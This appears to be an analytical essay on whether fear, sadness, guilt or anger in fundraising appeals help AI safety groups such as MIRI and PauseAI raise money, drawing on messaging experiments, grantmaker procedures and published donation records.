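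Levine and Kline (2019) found in *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism* that warnings can even discourage action. For one experiment, in May 2016, they and an environmental organization bought the email addresses of about 100,000 women over 25 from Care2, an online community for people who support good causes. A third of the women received a plain message in favor of clean energy. Another third read that action on climate change would reduce people's exposure to food and water shortages and heat-related health problems. The rest received a positive version. According to Pacific Standard's *Fear-Based Climate Appeals Can Be Counterproductive*, Levine and Kline concluded that the usual case for cutting carbon emissions "may unintentionally make policy change less likely."

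This experiment had more than 30,000 women in each group, making it more than ten times the size of the one in Ohio. It is weaker evidence about charity because it measured political activism. Its wording, which included a sentence about being less affected by water shortages, was also much milder than AI safety warnings such as "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

Discouragement might come from a loss of confidence. Cruz Nichols, who studied political messages aimed at Latinos in the United States, argues that a threat alone can immobilize people because it makes them feel less equipped to respond. Levine and Stiles (2016), in *Does rhetoric about political inequality reduce citizen engagement?*, raise a similar worry about telling citizens that some people's voices count for far more than theirs. AI campaigners often say this, with good reason, when they complain that a handful of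 companies are making decisions for the whole world. A reader could easily conclude that a $50 gift would do nothing to change that.

### Climate messages and tree planting

Climate change is the closest parallel to AI risk that researchers have tested on a large scale. Both are shared dangers that no single donor can noticeably reduce, and both have opponents who say the warnings are exaggerated. In the largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages and exercises with the same control group across 63 countries. It measured beliefs, support for climate policies, willingness to share information and a form of action that required effort.

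The action was a tedious task that people could volunteer for and stop whenever they liked. They searched through numbers for particular combinations in order to have trees planted, according to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which uses data from 51,224 of the participants. The control group did the same task after reading a passage of literature.

In the tournament, gloomy messages made people more willing to share information about climate change but less willing to work to get trees planted. This should worry any campaign that judges its success by how far its warnings spread. MIRI can count the views of its videos and the people who pass on its book, but those counts may not show whether its warnings make people more willing to put in effort.

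However, something other than gloom may have put people off. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 11 approaches in the tournament increased climate action and several reduced it. One of the approaches that reduced it was a friendly message about working together, according to *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*. Perhaps people who had just read or written something about the climate felt they had done their share. If so, almost any message would have reduced their effort, and we can learn little about fear from the result.

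Searching through numbers also differs from giving money because it takes patience, which a person may run out of halfway through an online study, while a donation takes about a minute and uses money the person may miss later. Many participants came from convenience samples, so they don't represent their countries. The tournament is strong evidence that sharing and effort can move in opposite directions, but it is only weak evidence about how an alarming letter affects donations.

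Newer research has not filled this gap. Sinclair and colleagues ran their own tournament with 7,624 American adults and 17 strategies. Some participants imagined a bad future in which people had failed to deal with climate change, and others a good one in which they had succeeded. This is closer to a test of frightening scenes than anything in the charity studies. But the researchers measured intentions, including the intention to donate, and intentions only weakly predict what people do.

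### Fear, sadness, guilt and anger

Fundraisers and researchers often call an appeal "negative" without saying which bad feeling it is meant to produce. People are usually afraid of something that may happen to them, sad about something that has happened to someone, guilty about something they have failed to do, and angry at whoever is responsible. These feelings may lead to different responses, because a frightened person can feel safer in ways other than donating, while someone who feels guilty about not giving can fix that only by giving.

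The studies with the best results for negative appeals mostly did not test fear. *Positive appeals are liked, but negative appeals work better* used negative advertisements meant to make people feel guilty and generally bad. The keywords of the 2018 article by Erlandsson and colleagues describe its two kinds of appeal as "negative/sad" and "positive/happy." The television viewers seem to have felt obligation and shame.

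Miller and Krosnick defined "threat" as the belief that powerful people were trying to change a policy for the worse. Miller had earlier found that this belief was unrelated to anxiety and affected political behavior without it. A woman who read the letter could therefore have calmly decided that the bills were dangerous and written a check, or she could have been furious, since the letter accused "anti-choice members of Congress" of wanting to take away abortion rights. The researchers sent no questionnaire with the letters, so nobody knows what the readers felt.

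The table gives an invented line from an AI charity for each feeling, with the nearest evidence from actual behavior.

| Feeling | Invented line | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | "Your daughter may not live to finish school." | Palosaari and colleagues found no significant effect of threat on climate donations |
| Sadness | "Walter gave his savings to a machine that had copied his grandson's voice." | Erlandsson and colleagues raised as much or more with sad appeals as with happy ones |
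| Guilt | "You have read our research for six years. Have you ever helped to pay for it?" | Fisher and colleagues found more calls after negative appeals |
| Anger | "Five companies are gambling with your life, and you never got a vote." | Miller and Krosnick got 11 gifts with a threat and 6 without, if the threat made readers angry |

Of the four feelings, fear has the weakest support, and a warning of extinction most naturally produces fear. Sadness has the best support, but a sad appeal needs a victim. An organization that works on fraud or on chatbots that harm children can find victims, while MIRI would have to use victims of a problem it does not work on.

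The distinction also separates the belief that disaster is likely from the feeling that frightening language tries to produce. If Miller was right that believing in a threat can lead people to act without any anxiety, an organization might gain from stating a high probability or a short deadline and get nothing from the burial scenes. Nobody has tested this with donors to AI safety, though it would be easy to compare a letter that plainly states a 60% chance of catastrophe with one that describes the catastrophe without a number.

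AI campaigners have most recently tried appealing to anger. MIRI's "Do Not Accept" campaign accuses AI companies of exposing people to dangers they never agreed to, which is more like a consumer complaint than an attempt to frighten. Making people angry at the companies also gives them a reason to pay a charity to fight back. The only evidence that this raises money is five extra gifts in Ohio.

### Whether alarm wears out

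Miller and Krosnick suspected that their threat letter did poorly partly because the women had already received so many, a problem they call threat fatigue. A group that keeps announcing emergencies may come to look manipulative, or ineffective because the emergency never seems to end. Miller and Krosnick proposed, but did not test, that threats help recruit members but make it harder to keep them active. This matters because a donor who gives every year is worth much more to an organization than one who gives once in a panic.

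None of the experiments described here followed donors long enough to show how alarm affects giving over time. Bloomerang's *Do Negativity And Alarm Really Raise More Funds?*, a blog post by a company that serves fundraisers, quotes the head of a nonprofit who is tired of mail full of words like "terrifying" and says that it only depresses him. He is advised that negative images suit an organization that needs money quickly, and that stories of progress work better over time. The post also claims that repeat donors and major donors want a positive message. That contradicts what Witte's theory implies for a billionaire who can afford to make a difference, but the post gives no data on major donors.

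MIRI is an unusual case because it went years without fundraising. Its readers received no alarming requests for money in that time, but many kept reading its warnings. If the warnings themselves cause fatigue, the break will not have reduced it. MIRI's new subscribers would be a better audience for a test, since some of them first heard the argument this autumn.

### When negative appeals brought in money

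A few circumstances recur in the studies where sad, guilt-inducing or threatening appeals did well. They may be coincidences, because the researchers rarely varied them on purpose. The last row of the table is only Miller and Krosnick's guess. The table's ratings are a judgment about the appeals AI safety organizations published in 2025 and 2026.

| Circumstance | Where it comes from | How well AI appeals meet it |
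|---|---|---|
| Readers already accept that the problem is real and severe | Larger gifts for famines than for schoolbooks | Well on LessWrong, poorly with the general public |
| Somebody else is suffering, and readers can picture them | Sad advertisements; appeals about benefits to others | Poorly |
| Readers can see what a gift achieves | The leprosy messages | Partly: a salary or a stipend, seldom a safer world |
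| Readers feel that they owe something | Pledge breaks on public television | Poorly, except for Lightcone |
| An identifiable opponent is about to do something specific | The abortion rights letters | Partly, and best in campaigns against AI companies |
| The organization asks for money, not effort | Threat did better with gifts than with postcards; gloom reduced tree planting | Well in donation appeals, poorly when PauseAI US asks for phone calls |
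| Readers have not heard the warning many times before | The threat fatigue hypothesis | Poorly in most year-end appeals, well with new subscribers |

The first and last rows conflict, because people who already accept that AI could kill everyone have usually heard the warning many times. Recent converts are the exception, and newcomers' response to Soares's talk at Harvard suggests that they exist. An organization that wants to raise money with alarm would do best to write to such people within a few weeks of their conversion, while the danger is still news to them.

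The row about opponents is the easiest to improve. A bill in Congress has sponsors, opponents and a vote, so a letter about one can give readers someone to oppose and a date to worry about, which a warning about superintelligence does not. PauseAI US already lobbies on legislation, and it could write to tell readers which committee will vote on which bill and what the AI companies are doing to stop it. That letter would closely resemble NARAL Ohio's, and it could be as urgent as MIRI's appeal without mentioning the end of the world.

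## What foundations and grantmakers ask for

Institutional funders usually publish a call for proposals that describes a danger and the work they want to pay for, and organizations respond with a plan and a budget. Applicants therefore don't have to warn the funder about the danger, as a charity writing to the public does.

### Funders' own warnings

The Astralis Foundation's funding call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which closed on October 23, 2026, shows how alarming a funder's own language can be. Astralis offered about $10 million for work on how countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan could make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. It predicts that AI systems able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and perhaps much sooner, and one heading in the call is "The window is closing." Astralis warns of biological or cyber weapons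 that are extraordinarily hard to defend against, a small group with power that nobody could check, and AI systems that permanently disempower people or cause "total human extinction."

This is more alarming than the appeals that Forethought and PauseAI sent to the public in 2025, though it reads like a policy paper. Astralis mentions extinction in three words at the end of a list and doesn't quantify the risk.

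Other funders write in a similar way. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* warns that AI could give a few people extreme control over everybody else, and that key steps toward this could come within five years. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 offer of grants, computing power and office space, mentions a risk of "civilization-destroying capabilities." The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) told applicants to its 2026 round on human self-enhancement that "AI could entirely replace the human species, and we don't want that." Professional grantmakers presumably don't find such language distasteful, since they publish it under their own names.

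But a funder can issue a warning without rewarding applicants who repeat it. The first of Astralis's five project areas is helping middle powers recognize what is at stake, so the foundation would pay somebody to alarm the Canadian government. Astralis is already convinced of the danger, so to win that grant, the applicant has to convince it that the plan would work on that government.

Funders award some grants without an open call. Coefficient Giving closed its call on AI governance on January 25, 2026, and assigned more staff to find and fill gaps themselves, according to a copy of the notice in Granted AI's *Request for Proposals*. The call had covered research, and Granted AI also lists general support for established organizations with a proven record of reducing catastrophic risk. A new group would not have that record, however it worded its application.

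### What applicants supply

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published the most detailed application form. SFF has since replaced an earlier version, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, but that version shows what a funder that takes human extinction seriously wanted to know.

| Subject | What the applicant had to supply |
|---|---|
| Plan | One to three sentences on how it would improve humanity's long-term prospects, in at most 1,000 characters |
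| Money | A one-page budget, the funds already available, the smallest grant worth having, and what would change if SFF gave about half |
| People | An organization chart and an anonymized list of salaries |
| Confidence | How sure the applicant was of its spending plan, in percentages if possible |
| Other funders | Requests under way, large recent gifts, and refusals with a guess at the reasons |
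| Record | An attachment on the organization's history and, optionally, three impressive links |

SFF wanted applicants to give probabilities about their spending. Its model answer begins "I'm 60% sure that" and continues with something the organization intends to do with the money. SFF did not ask how likely catastrophe was or when it might come. An applicant could describe the danger in the plan or the attachment, but the 1,000 characters, about one long paragraph, also had to cover the request and the activities.

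The form also had no question about targets or measures of success. SFF only recommends grants, and it says it generally does not track what grantees do afterwards (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). It fits poorly with the usual picture of a foundation that ties grants to measurable results. Its reviewers have to judge from a short plan, a budget and whatever they already know about the people involved.

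Funders of work on nuclear weapons have been more explicit about what a plan must show. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), from a consortium that includes Longview, required "a clear, plausible link" between what a project does and a lower risk. Most AI safety appeals leave readers to work out how a researcher or a phone call would make the world safer. SFF asked for a version of this link in the plan for impact, so an organization that can't explain how its work reduces the danger has more trouble with institutions than with the public.

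The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants. In 2022 it distributed $12 million among more than 250 projects, an average of less than $48,000 each. It belongs to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds in the effective altruism movement, and it expected a clear majority of the projects in its early 2025 round to be about reducing existential risk from AI. Its application form was always open to anyone. Grantable's *EA Funds*, a copy of the application instructions, encourages people to apply even if they doubt they are eligible, because some past applicants with that doubt were funded.

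These funders can also accommodate an applicant's deadlines. According to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, the Long-Term Future Fund aimed to decide within six weeks and typically took three, and applicants who needed an answer within days could say so on the form. Astralis promised a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. An SFF round takes six to eight months, but its speculation grants usually pay out within a month of approval. An organization about to run out of money can therefore state its deadline on a form or apply to a faster program, whereas Lightcone had to tell the public that it might close.

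### How SFF's reviewers decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, after the simulation at its center. Tallinn developed it with Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, and three others. According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders agree on four to twelve "recommenders," who read the applications and then meet several times with the funders to work out grant amounts in an app. The funders always make the final decision.

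An application normally needs a speculation grant before it can enter a round. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses who approves these grants, and the approvers may remain anonymous. In 2026 the main track had six recommenders, and the smaller freedom and fairness tracks had three each.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) describes a version of the process in which recommenders estimated how much good more money would do at each organization, rather than voting yes or no. The app simulated the outcome if the funders delegated their money to different recommenders. The results favored projects that at least one recommender was excited about over projects that all of them agreed on.

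A simplified example shows why this matters for alarmed applicants. Suppose six recommenders each have $1 million to spend. One thinks a protest group is the best use of money in the field and would give it $500,000, while the other five would give it nothing. The group would lose a majority vote five to one, but it would get $500,000 if each recommender spent their share separately. Now suppose all six consider a research group quite good but would fund ten others first, which would use up their money. The research group would get nothing, even though no recommender objected to it.

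A message that one reviewer loves and five dislike hurts an applicant less at SFF than at a foundation whose committee has to agree. SFF calls its approach hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures in exchange for a few great successes, and it tells applicants that the outcome depends on who reviews them. The recommenders change every year, and unsuccessful applicants may reapply in the next round.

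Recommenders can also come from the same audience as the donors who read year-end appeals. For its 2026 rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked readers of LessWrong to suggest candidates for recommender. Someone who gave $200 after reading MIRI's appeal on the site in December could therefore help allocate millions of dollars the following summer.

### Refusals without reasons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives feedback only to organizations it has recommended for funding, so rejections that mention an applicant's tone will be scarce whether or not tone affects funding decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund has published reports on its grants, but it lets applicants choose whether to have a public report. Outsiders therefore mostly see praise for successful applicants who agreed to publicity.

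The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has probably collected better evidence than anyone has published on whether alarm puts off grantmakers. Its old application form required applicants to name funders who had turned them down for similar work and to guess why. Those guesses might be wrong or self-serving, but a few hundred of them would show whether organizations that express alarm think their message cost them money.

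The same question lets one funder's refusal affect another's decision. SFF also asked about funders who had stopped supporting an organization, and it may pass applications on to other funders. Knowing about earlier refusals can help a reviewer notice a serious problem, but it can also let one grantmaker's dislike of a message lead to several refusals that look independent.

### Why another warning may change nothing

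The simplest explanation for institutional indifference is that reviewers already believe in the danger. The Long-Term Future Fund takes existential risk as its starting point, and SFF's name contains the word "survival." Even a reviewer who thinks the applicant's estimate is much too high, or too low, may have no reason to change the ranking. Suppose that reviewers value a grant by multiplying the probability of catastrophe, P, by the fraction of that probability that the grant would remove, r:

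value of a grant = P × r

For the same money, group A would remove one part in 10,000 of the risk and group B one part in 20,000. If P is 10%, A lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 and B by one in 200,000. If P is 90%, both grants do nine times as much good, but A is still twice as good as B because P scales both benefits equally.

The probability of an AI catastrophe matters when a funder divides money between AI and another cause, such as malaria. A foundation that became convinced the probability was higher might move money into AI safety. Coefficient Giving's rapid growth in this area is consistent with that, although it also had more money to spend. But every AI safety organization could compete for the additional money, including the calm ones, so an applicant that damaged its reputation by giving the warning would share the benefit with all its competitors.

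A credible claim that time is short can change which applicant gets a grant, because it changes how useful their projects are relative to each other. If the decisive period is the next three years, a program whose first doctoral students graduate in five does little good, while a campaign for a bill now before Congress could still help. A higher probability of doom normally doesn't change the choice between applicants, which may be why funders' own calls for proposals mention urgency so often but not percentages.

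Funders also have better sources on timing than their applicants. In a footnote, Astralis names recent analyses that influenced its view, including work by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These published forecasts did alarm Astralis, so an applicant who repeats them is telling the foundation what it has already read.

High estimates of AI risk now come from people grantmakers would find hard to dismiss. Paul Christiano helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback and wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, according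 to Forbes Australia, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years."

Statements like this make it harder for a reviewer to treat an alarmed applicant's high estimate as a sign of poor judgment. They also make the estimate less useful for standing out, because anyone can cite Christiano.

Reviewers who read dozens of applications also have reason to skip the warnings, because they have to compare applicants. SFF's old form ends by thanking applicants for making their information "easy for us to digest and compare alongside other organizations." Reviewers can compare budgets and staff, but a warning about extinction doesn't help them choose if every applicant includes one.

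Fear may still influence reviewers. A vivid description might make a reviewer feel a danger he had accepted only in theory, or argue harder for a grant in a meeting. This could affect SFF's grants in particular, because SFF gives so much weight to a single recommender's excitement. No funder seems to have compared alarmed and calm versions of the same application, though the experiment would be cheap.

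### Reputation and politics

The other common explanation is that institutions have more to lose. A small donor who supports an embarrassing protest has wasted $50, while a foundation may have to answer for it to partners, journalists and politicians. The Long-Term Future Fund says its work requires "a careful eye towards downside risk mitigation", meaning it tries not to fund projects that could make things worse. Lightcone lost grants for political or institutional reasons, but not because it had warned of extinction too loudly.

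garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, describes a related worry, that funders who support partisan groups will alienate the other party and make AI safety a partisan cause. The post argues that this gets politics backwards when an issue is popular. President Trump backed down on tariffs and on the occupation of Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. garrison adds that groups seldom refuse money because the funder also supports their opponents, except perhaps when the funder is as famous a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch, and recommends funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk as well.

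Two examples can't show how Trump would respond to pressure over AI, and garrison concedes that persuading him to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market would be exceedingly difficult. Garrison also names no funder who turned down a group for this reason. The worry is about taking sides rather than alarm. A partisan leaflet on data centers and electricity bills could raise this worry without frightening anyone, while MIRI's warning that everyone will die favors neither party.

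Tax law also complicates political work for funders. American charities, known as 501(c)(3) organizations, may lobby only to a limited extent. Groups with 501(c)(4) status may lobby freely, but donors can't deduct their gifts. SFF requires nonprofits to have charity status or be hosted by a charity, which makes it harder for a pure lobbying group to apply, whatever the tone of its application.

### PauseAI US and the 2024 round

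The best-known refusal in this field involved PauseAI US, a protest group. In November 2024, it announced that it had received nothing in SFF's main round, after receiving several speculation grants, and had money only until the end of the year (PauseAI US, 2024). Elmore, its head, wrote that the result had caught her "off-guard."

The earlier grants make it hard to read this as a judgment by SFF on alarm. People whom Tallinn or SFF's advisers trusted had already reviewed PauseAI US and approved money for it. SFF notes that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, but applications without one rarely enter a round, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone who asks gets one. PauseAI US had therefore passed a real screening before different judges turned it down in a round with more competitors.

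A reader asked what SFF had said about its decision, but nobody in the exchange cited a reason from SFF. The replies discussed Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. One commenter thought he let others choose the grants because of this conflict of interest, and suspected that those others favored the industry more than they realized. Another replied that his reasons for delegating were mostly unrelated to the conflict.

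A funder with shares in AI companies could lose money from a pause. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI, and asks what would happen to the field's funding if the companies lost 80% of their value. But SFF offered MIRI a large matching grant the following year, even though MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence. If SFF chose groups to protect Tallinn's investments, MIRI should have been among the first to lose its support.

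Prospective donors in the same discussion asked about competence. One was confident that PauseAI US could run protests but less sure about its lobbying, and asked why anyone should expect Felix De Simone, who led the lobbying, to be good at it. De Simone replied that he had met with about 60 legislative offices during successful environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California, and had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August. He also said he presented a pause to lawmakers as "pro-safe innovation." Another reader worried that public campaigning would polarize the debate. Elmore replied that the group was bipartisan and that harder politics was a reason to stay involved.

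PauseAI US wrote its public appeal much like a grant application. It introduced its staff and their previous work, listed salaries of $260,000 a year, up to $15,000 for events and about $24,000 for operating costs, and asked for $150,000 to last until mid-2025. Readers asked the kind of questions that a foundation's staff would ask. Only one brought up the probability of extinction, and he doubted the risk and wanted to know what the group could offer people like him.

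### The message or the method

If funders object to alarming messages, MIRI should have more trouble raising money than the protest groups, because its warnings are more frightening. If funders object to protest, the protest groups should have more trouble.

| Organization | Message in its appeals | Main methods | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence | A book, public outreach and policy research | SFF offered a matching grant in 2025 |
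| PauseAI US | Pause AI before it is too late | Protest and lobbying | Speculation grants from SFF, then nothing in the 2024 main round |
| PauseAI | Little about the danger | Protest and local chapters | The Future of Life Institute became its largest donor |

SFF's decisions fit an objection to protest better than an objection to alarm. But they came from different rounds with different recommenders, and MIRI had two decades of history with many of the people involved, while PauseAI US was new and had just hired someone to run its operations. The Future of Life Institute's support for PauseAI shows that a funder can be comfortable with protest. The institute campaigns against the AI race too, so it may see a protest group as an ally where a research funder sees a risk to its reputation.

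The latest complaint about funders is also mostly about which methods they support. In the November 2026 post, Gates argues that grassroots advocacy, perhaps together with public communication, may be the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency and potential. The complaint covers both charities and 501(c)(4) groups. Two years earlier, a supporter of PauseAI US wrote that he was disappointed that the big funders were still overwhelmingly focused on technical work.

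Gates doesn't say how many grassroots groups applied for grants and failed, and the groups wrote most of the descriptions of their own work. No one, including funders, commented on the LessWrong post in its first days. Gates's explanation is that the grassroots area "is not covered." If so, funders have overlooked these groups more than rejected them, and a plain list of organizations with their budgets might help more than a stronger warning.

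A foundation's slow procedures could do as much harm as its disapproval. Gates points out that moving money takes time, and that turning it into results takes more. A group that applied to SFF just before the April deadline in 2026 could expect a recommendation in September and the money after that. If the time left to slow AI down is as short as Gates thinks, a foundation that fully agreed with a group's warning could still pay too late.

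## What the donation records show and cannot show

Groups that foundations overlook or fund too late can turn to the public, and a few have published what the public gave. Their records have an advantage over most research on charity appeals because the donors gave their own money, and some gave a lot. But each organization sent everyone the same appeal, so nobody knows how much a calmer or more frightening one would have raised from the same people.

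### MIRI's drive of December 2025

MIRI asked donors for $4.4 million and received $1,802,437, or 41% of that amount. This secured the full $1.6 million match from SFF and brought the total to $3.4 million. MIRI calls that total the strongest fundraising result in its history. About 350 people gave, and more than half were new to MIRI.

| Donors | Number | Share of the money | Approximate sum | Mean gift |
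|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | $1,118,000 | $7,210 |
| New | 195 | 38% | $685,000 | $3,510 |
| All | About 350 | 100% | $1,802,000 | $5,150 |

MIRI calls these people "small donors." $5,150 is small relative to MIRI's budget, covering less than six hours of its planned spending in 2026, but it is a lot of money for most people to give away. The term could wrongly suggest that thousands of $30 gifts funded this drive.

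The gifts were also more unequal than the mean suggests. About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more, and about 300 gave less. MIRI doesn't report each group's total, but we can work out what is plausible. If the 300 gave an average of $1,000 each, they supplied $300,000, and the other 50 supplied $1.5 million, or about $30,000 each. For the 300 to have supplied even half of the money, they would have had to average about $3,000, which is a lot for a group in which nobody gave much more than $5,000. So a few dozen people probably determined whether MIRI got its match.

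MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one person, so the true number of donors is higher than 350 and the true mean per donor is lower than $5,150. Its total includes employers' matching gifts and money from donor-advised funds. Some of that money arrived after New Year, which is partly why the total rose from just over $1.6 million in January to $1.8 million later.

If the book brought in donors, most of them should be among the 195 new ones. Those new donors gave $685,000, which is a rough upper limit on how much the book raised from new donors during the drive, excluding the matching money their gifts helped to release. The real figure is probably lower, because MIRI had not held a drive for six years, and some of the new donors may have read LessWrong for most of that time without anyone asking them to give to MIRI.

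Many of the 155 returning donors presumably first gave when MIRI was a research institute with a hopeful mission statement. MIRI said it didn't know how many past funders would also support its new work on communications and governance. These 155 did, and they gave most of the money, but they are only about 3% of the people who have ever contributed to MIRI. The others may have disliked the new message, lost interest in AI, or changed their email address since 2019.

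The timing of the gifts is more revealing. MIRI received $514,853 in the first 24 days of December and $1,287,584 in the last seven. On December 31 alone it received $582,427, about 27 times its daily average before December 25. The warning that everyone will die had been online since December 1, so it can't by itself explain why so many people gave on the 31st. It may have persuaded them weeks earlier, and the deadline may then have prompted them to give.

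### Ten years earlier

The calmer appeal of summer 2015 raised $631,957 from 263 donors, as Soares reported when it closed. American consumer prices rose by about 36% between the two drives, so that sum is worth roughly $860,000 in 2025 dollars.

| | Summer 2015 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from donors | $631,957 (about $860,000 in 2025 dollars) | $1,802,437 |
| Number of donors | 263 | About 350 |
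| Mean gift | $2,400 (about $3,270 in 2025 dollars) | $5,150 |
| Matching grant | None | $1.6 million |
| Deadline | End of a five-week summer drive | Last day of the American tax year |
| Recent publicity | Warnings from Bill Gates and others; Elon Musk's $10 million for AI safety research | A bestselling book |

After inflation, donors gave about 2.1 times as much in 2025. The number of donors rose by a third and the mean gift by nearly 60%, so most of the growth came from larger gifts. The pattern is consistent with LessWrong readers having become ten years older and richer. It doesn't look like the result of widespread new concern about AI, which would bring in many new donors giving modest sums. A few very large gifts could also produce the same pattern.

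The match makes even this comparison uncertain. In 2015 the large donors who would normally have put up matching money gave directly to the drive, so their gifts are part of the $631,957. MIRI didn't say how much they gave, so we can't subtract it. The 2025 figure in the table leaves out SFF's $1.6 million. By that figure, MIRI raised about twice as much as in 2015, or about four times as much if we add SFF's money.

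The doubling between the two drives doesn't show whether alarm helped or hurt fundraising. The December 2025 drive had a match, a bestseller and a tax deadline, all of which the 2015 drive lacked, and any of these could have raised more money without a change of tone. A calm letter in December 2025 might have raised half as much as the alarmed one, or twice as much.

### The gifts that came after the deadline

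MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the money it still needed. In January, however, an anonymous donor approached MIRI with an offer of $2.9 million to complete the target. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what all 350 December donors had given combined.

How much of MIRI's money came from individuals depends on how one classifies Moskovitz. He is an individual giving his own money, but that money also funds much of what Coefficient Giving and SFF give away. The table sorts the same $16.3 million in three ways.

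| Way of sorting | Individuals | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| By who made the gift | $14.7M (90%) | $1.6M from SFF (10%) |
| With Moskovitz counted as an institution | $4.7M (29%) | $11.6M (71%) |
| Gifts in the December drive against everything else | $1.8M (11%) | $14.5M, including both later gifts (89%) |

The two rows differ because of one man's decision, so it would be unfair to cite the first as proof that individuals give to alarming appeals or the second as proof that institutions do. Even SFF's $1.6 million came from a rich individual, since Tallinn funded its 2025 round.

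Moskovitz is best classed as a major donor. His gift shows that MIRI's message did not put off one of the field's most important funders, which is evidence against the idea that very alarmed organizations can raise money only from frightened members of the public. It doesn't show that the message attracted him. MIRI doesn't say why he gave, and he has supported AI safety for about ten years, so he is unlikely to have learned from a fundraising letter that AI might be dangerous.

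The anonymous gift is better evidence that the public appeal worked on a wealthy donor. By MIRI's January count, the drive was about $2.8 million short of its target, and the donor offered $2.9 million to complete it. If the appeal prompted the offer, MIRI raised more from one wealthy reader than from the other 350 donors combined. But the donor saw the warning, the published target and the disappointing total together, and any of them might have prompted the offer.

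### One bitcoin for PauseAI US

PauseAI US appealed to the public for donations in November 2024 after receiving nothing in SFF's main round. It asked for $150,000 and reported raising $100,000 (PauseAI US, 2024). This might suggest that supporters rescued a protest group after a foundation turned it down.

Manifund, which processed the gifts to PauseAI US, lists each one on the group's page. The twelve gifts were $50, $100, $100, $100, $400, $400, $500, $850, $1,000, $1,500, $5,000 and $90,000. The mean was $8,333, more than every gift except the largest, and the median was $450. The eleven smaller gifts totaled $10,000, enough to run the group for about twelve days at its published budget.

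The $90,000 almost certainly came from Greg Colbourn, who wrote under the appeal that he had given one bitcoin and intended to give a similar amount to the international PauseAI. In *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, he later put his gifts to the two organizations at $180,000. He was also the supporter who saw funding the group as almost the only hope of survival, so in this case a very alarmed person gave a large sum to an alarmed organization. He urged other people with a net worth of seven figures or more to do the same, arguing that there is no point in being rich when the world ends.

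Colbourn had worked on the problem for some time, and he was stepping back from running another charity to spend more time on slowing AI down. His alarm may well explain why he gave, but we can't infer from his gift that an alarming letter would have the same effect on someone who was not already worried.

Another donor, Jason, increased his gift because PauseAI US was doing better than any other group working on existential risk in the Effective Altruism Forum's online donation poll. He took that as a sign of broad support. His comment fits the finding by Saeri and colleagues that people give more when they see others give.

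In a grant notice from May, *PauseAI US* (2026), the Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000 for PauseAI US to tell the public that nobody should build powerful AI before people can make it safe. That is more than the whole 2024 drive raised, and it would cover 45% of the $440,000 annual budget given in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, which also set a goal of raising $1 million in 2026. The institute was funding the warning itself, so the warning can't have deterred it from giving.

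### PauseAI after October 2026

The international PauseAI also depends on the Future of Life Institute. PauseAI's funding page listed about €715,000 in income by December 2025, and the foundation gave roughly €420,000 of that, or about 59%. If half of Colbourn's $180,000 went to the international group, he and the institute together supplied about 70% of its income. When PauseAI announced the institute's support, it advertised four paid jobs and said the money would make it "bigger, better, and louder than ever before."

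In December 2025, PauseAI sought €21,000 from the public for volunteers' stipends, about 3% of the income it had listed. Even a very successful appeal on this scale could not have replaced the institute's grant.

PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026 and needed about $300,000 a year to keep its executive team. Its supporters were still protesting in November. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that the French branch had called a march from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy for November 14. A week later, hundreds of people joined a march called by PauseAI UK in London, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

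We can't tell from these marches whether the international organization found new money. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, and the British branch had to start raising its own funds in 2026. A protest movement can also keep marching after it stops paying salaries, an advantage over a research institute. In late November, Gates still described grassroots groups as very underfunded.

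PauseAI UK's figures are rare evidence of how much individuals give when the total includes no billionaire or cryptocurrency donations. The group needs around £100,000 a year. It collected about £5,000 soon after telling forum readers that its money was running out, and later reported about £13,000 from individuals over two months. At that rate it would raise £78,000 in a year, which is respectable for a group that had never before asked the public for money, but less than it needs. Around the time of the appeal, it had enough money for about three months.

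### Calmer organizations

To find out whether alarm raises more money, we would also want results from organizations that made calm appeals, but these are less complete. Forethought's fundraising page gives a target of $3.9 million but not the amount raised. It also gives separate instructions for Americans who want to donate more than $100,000, so the public appeal is evidently not aimed only at small donors.

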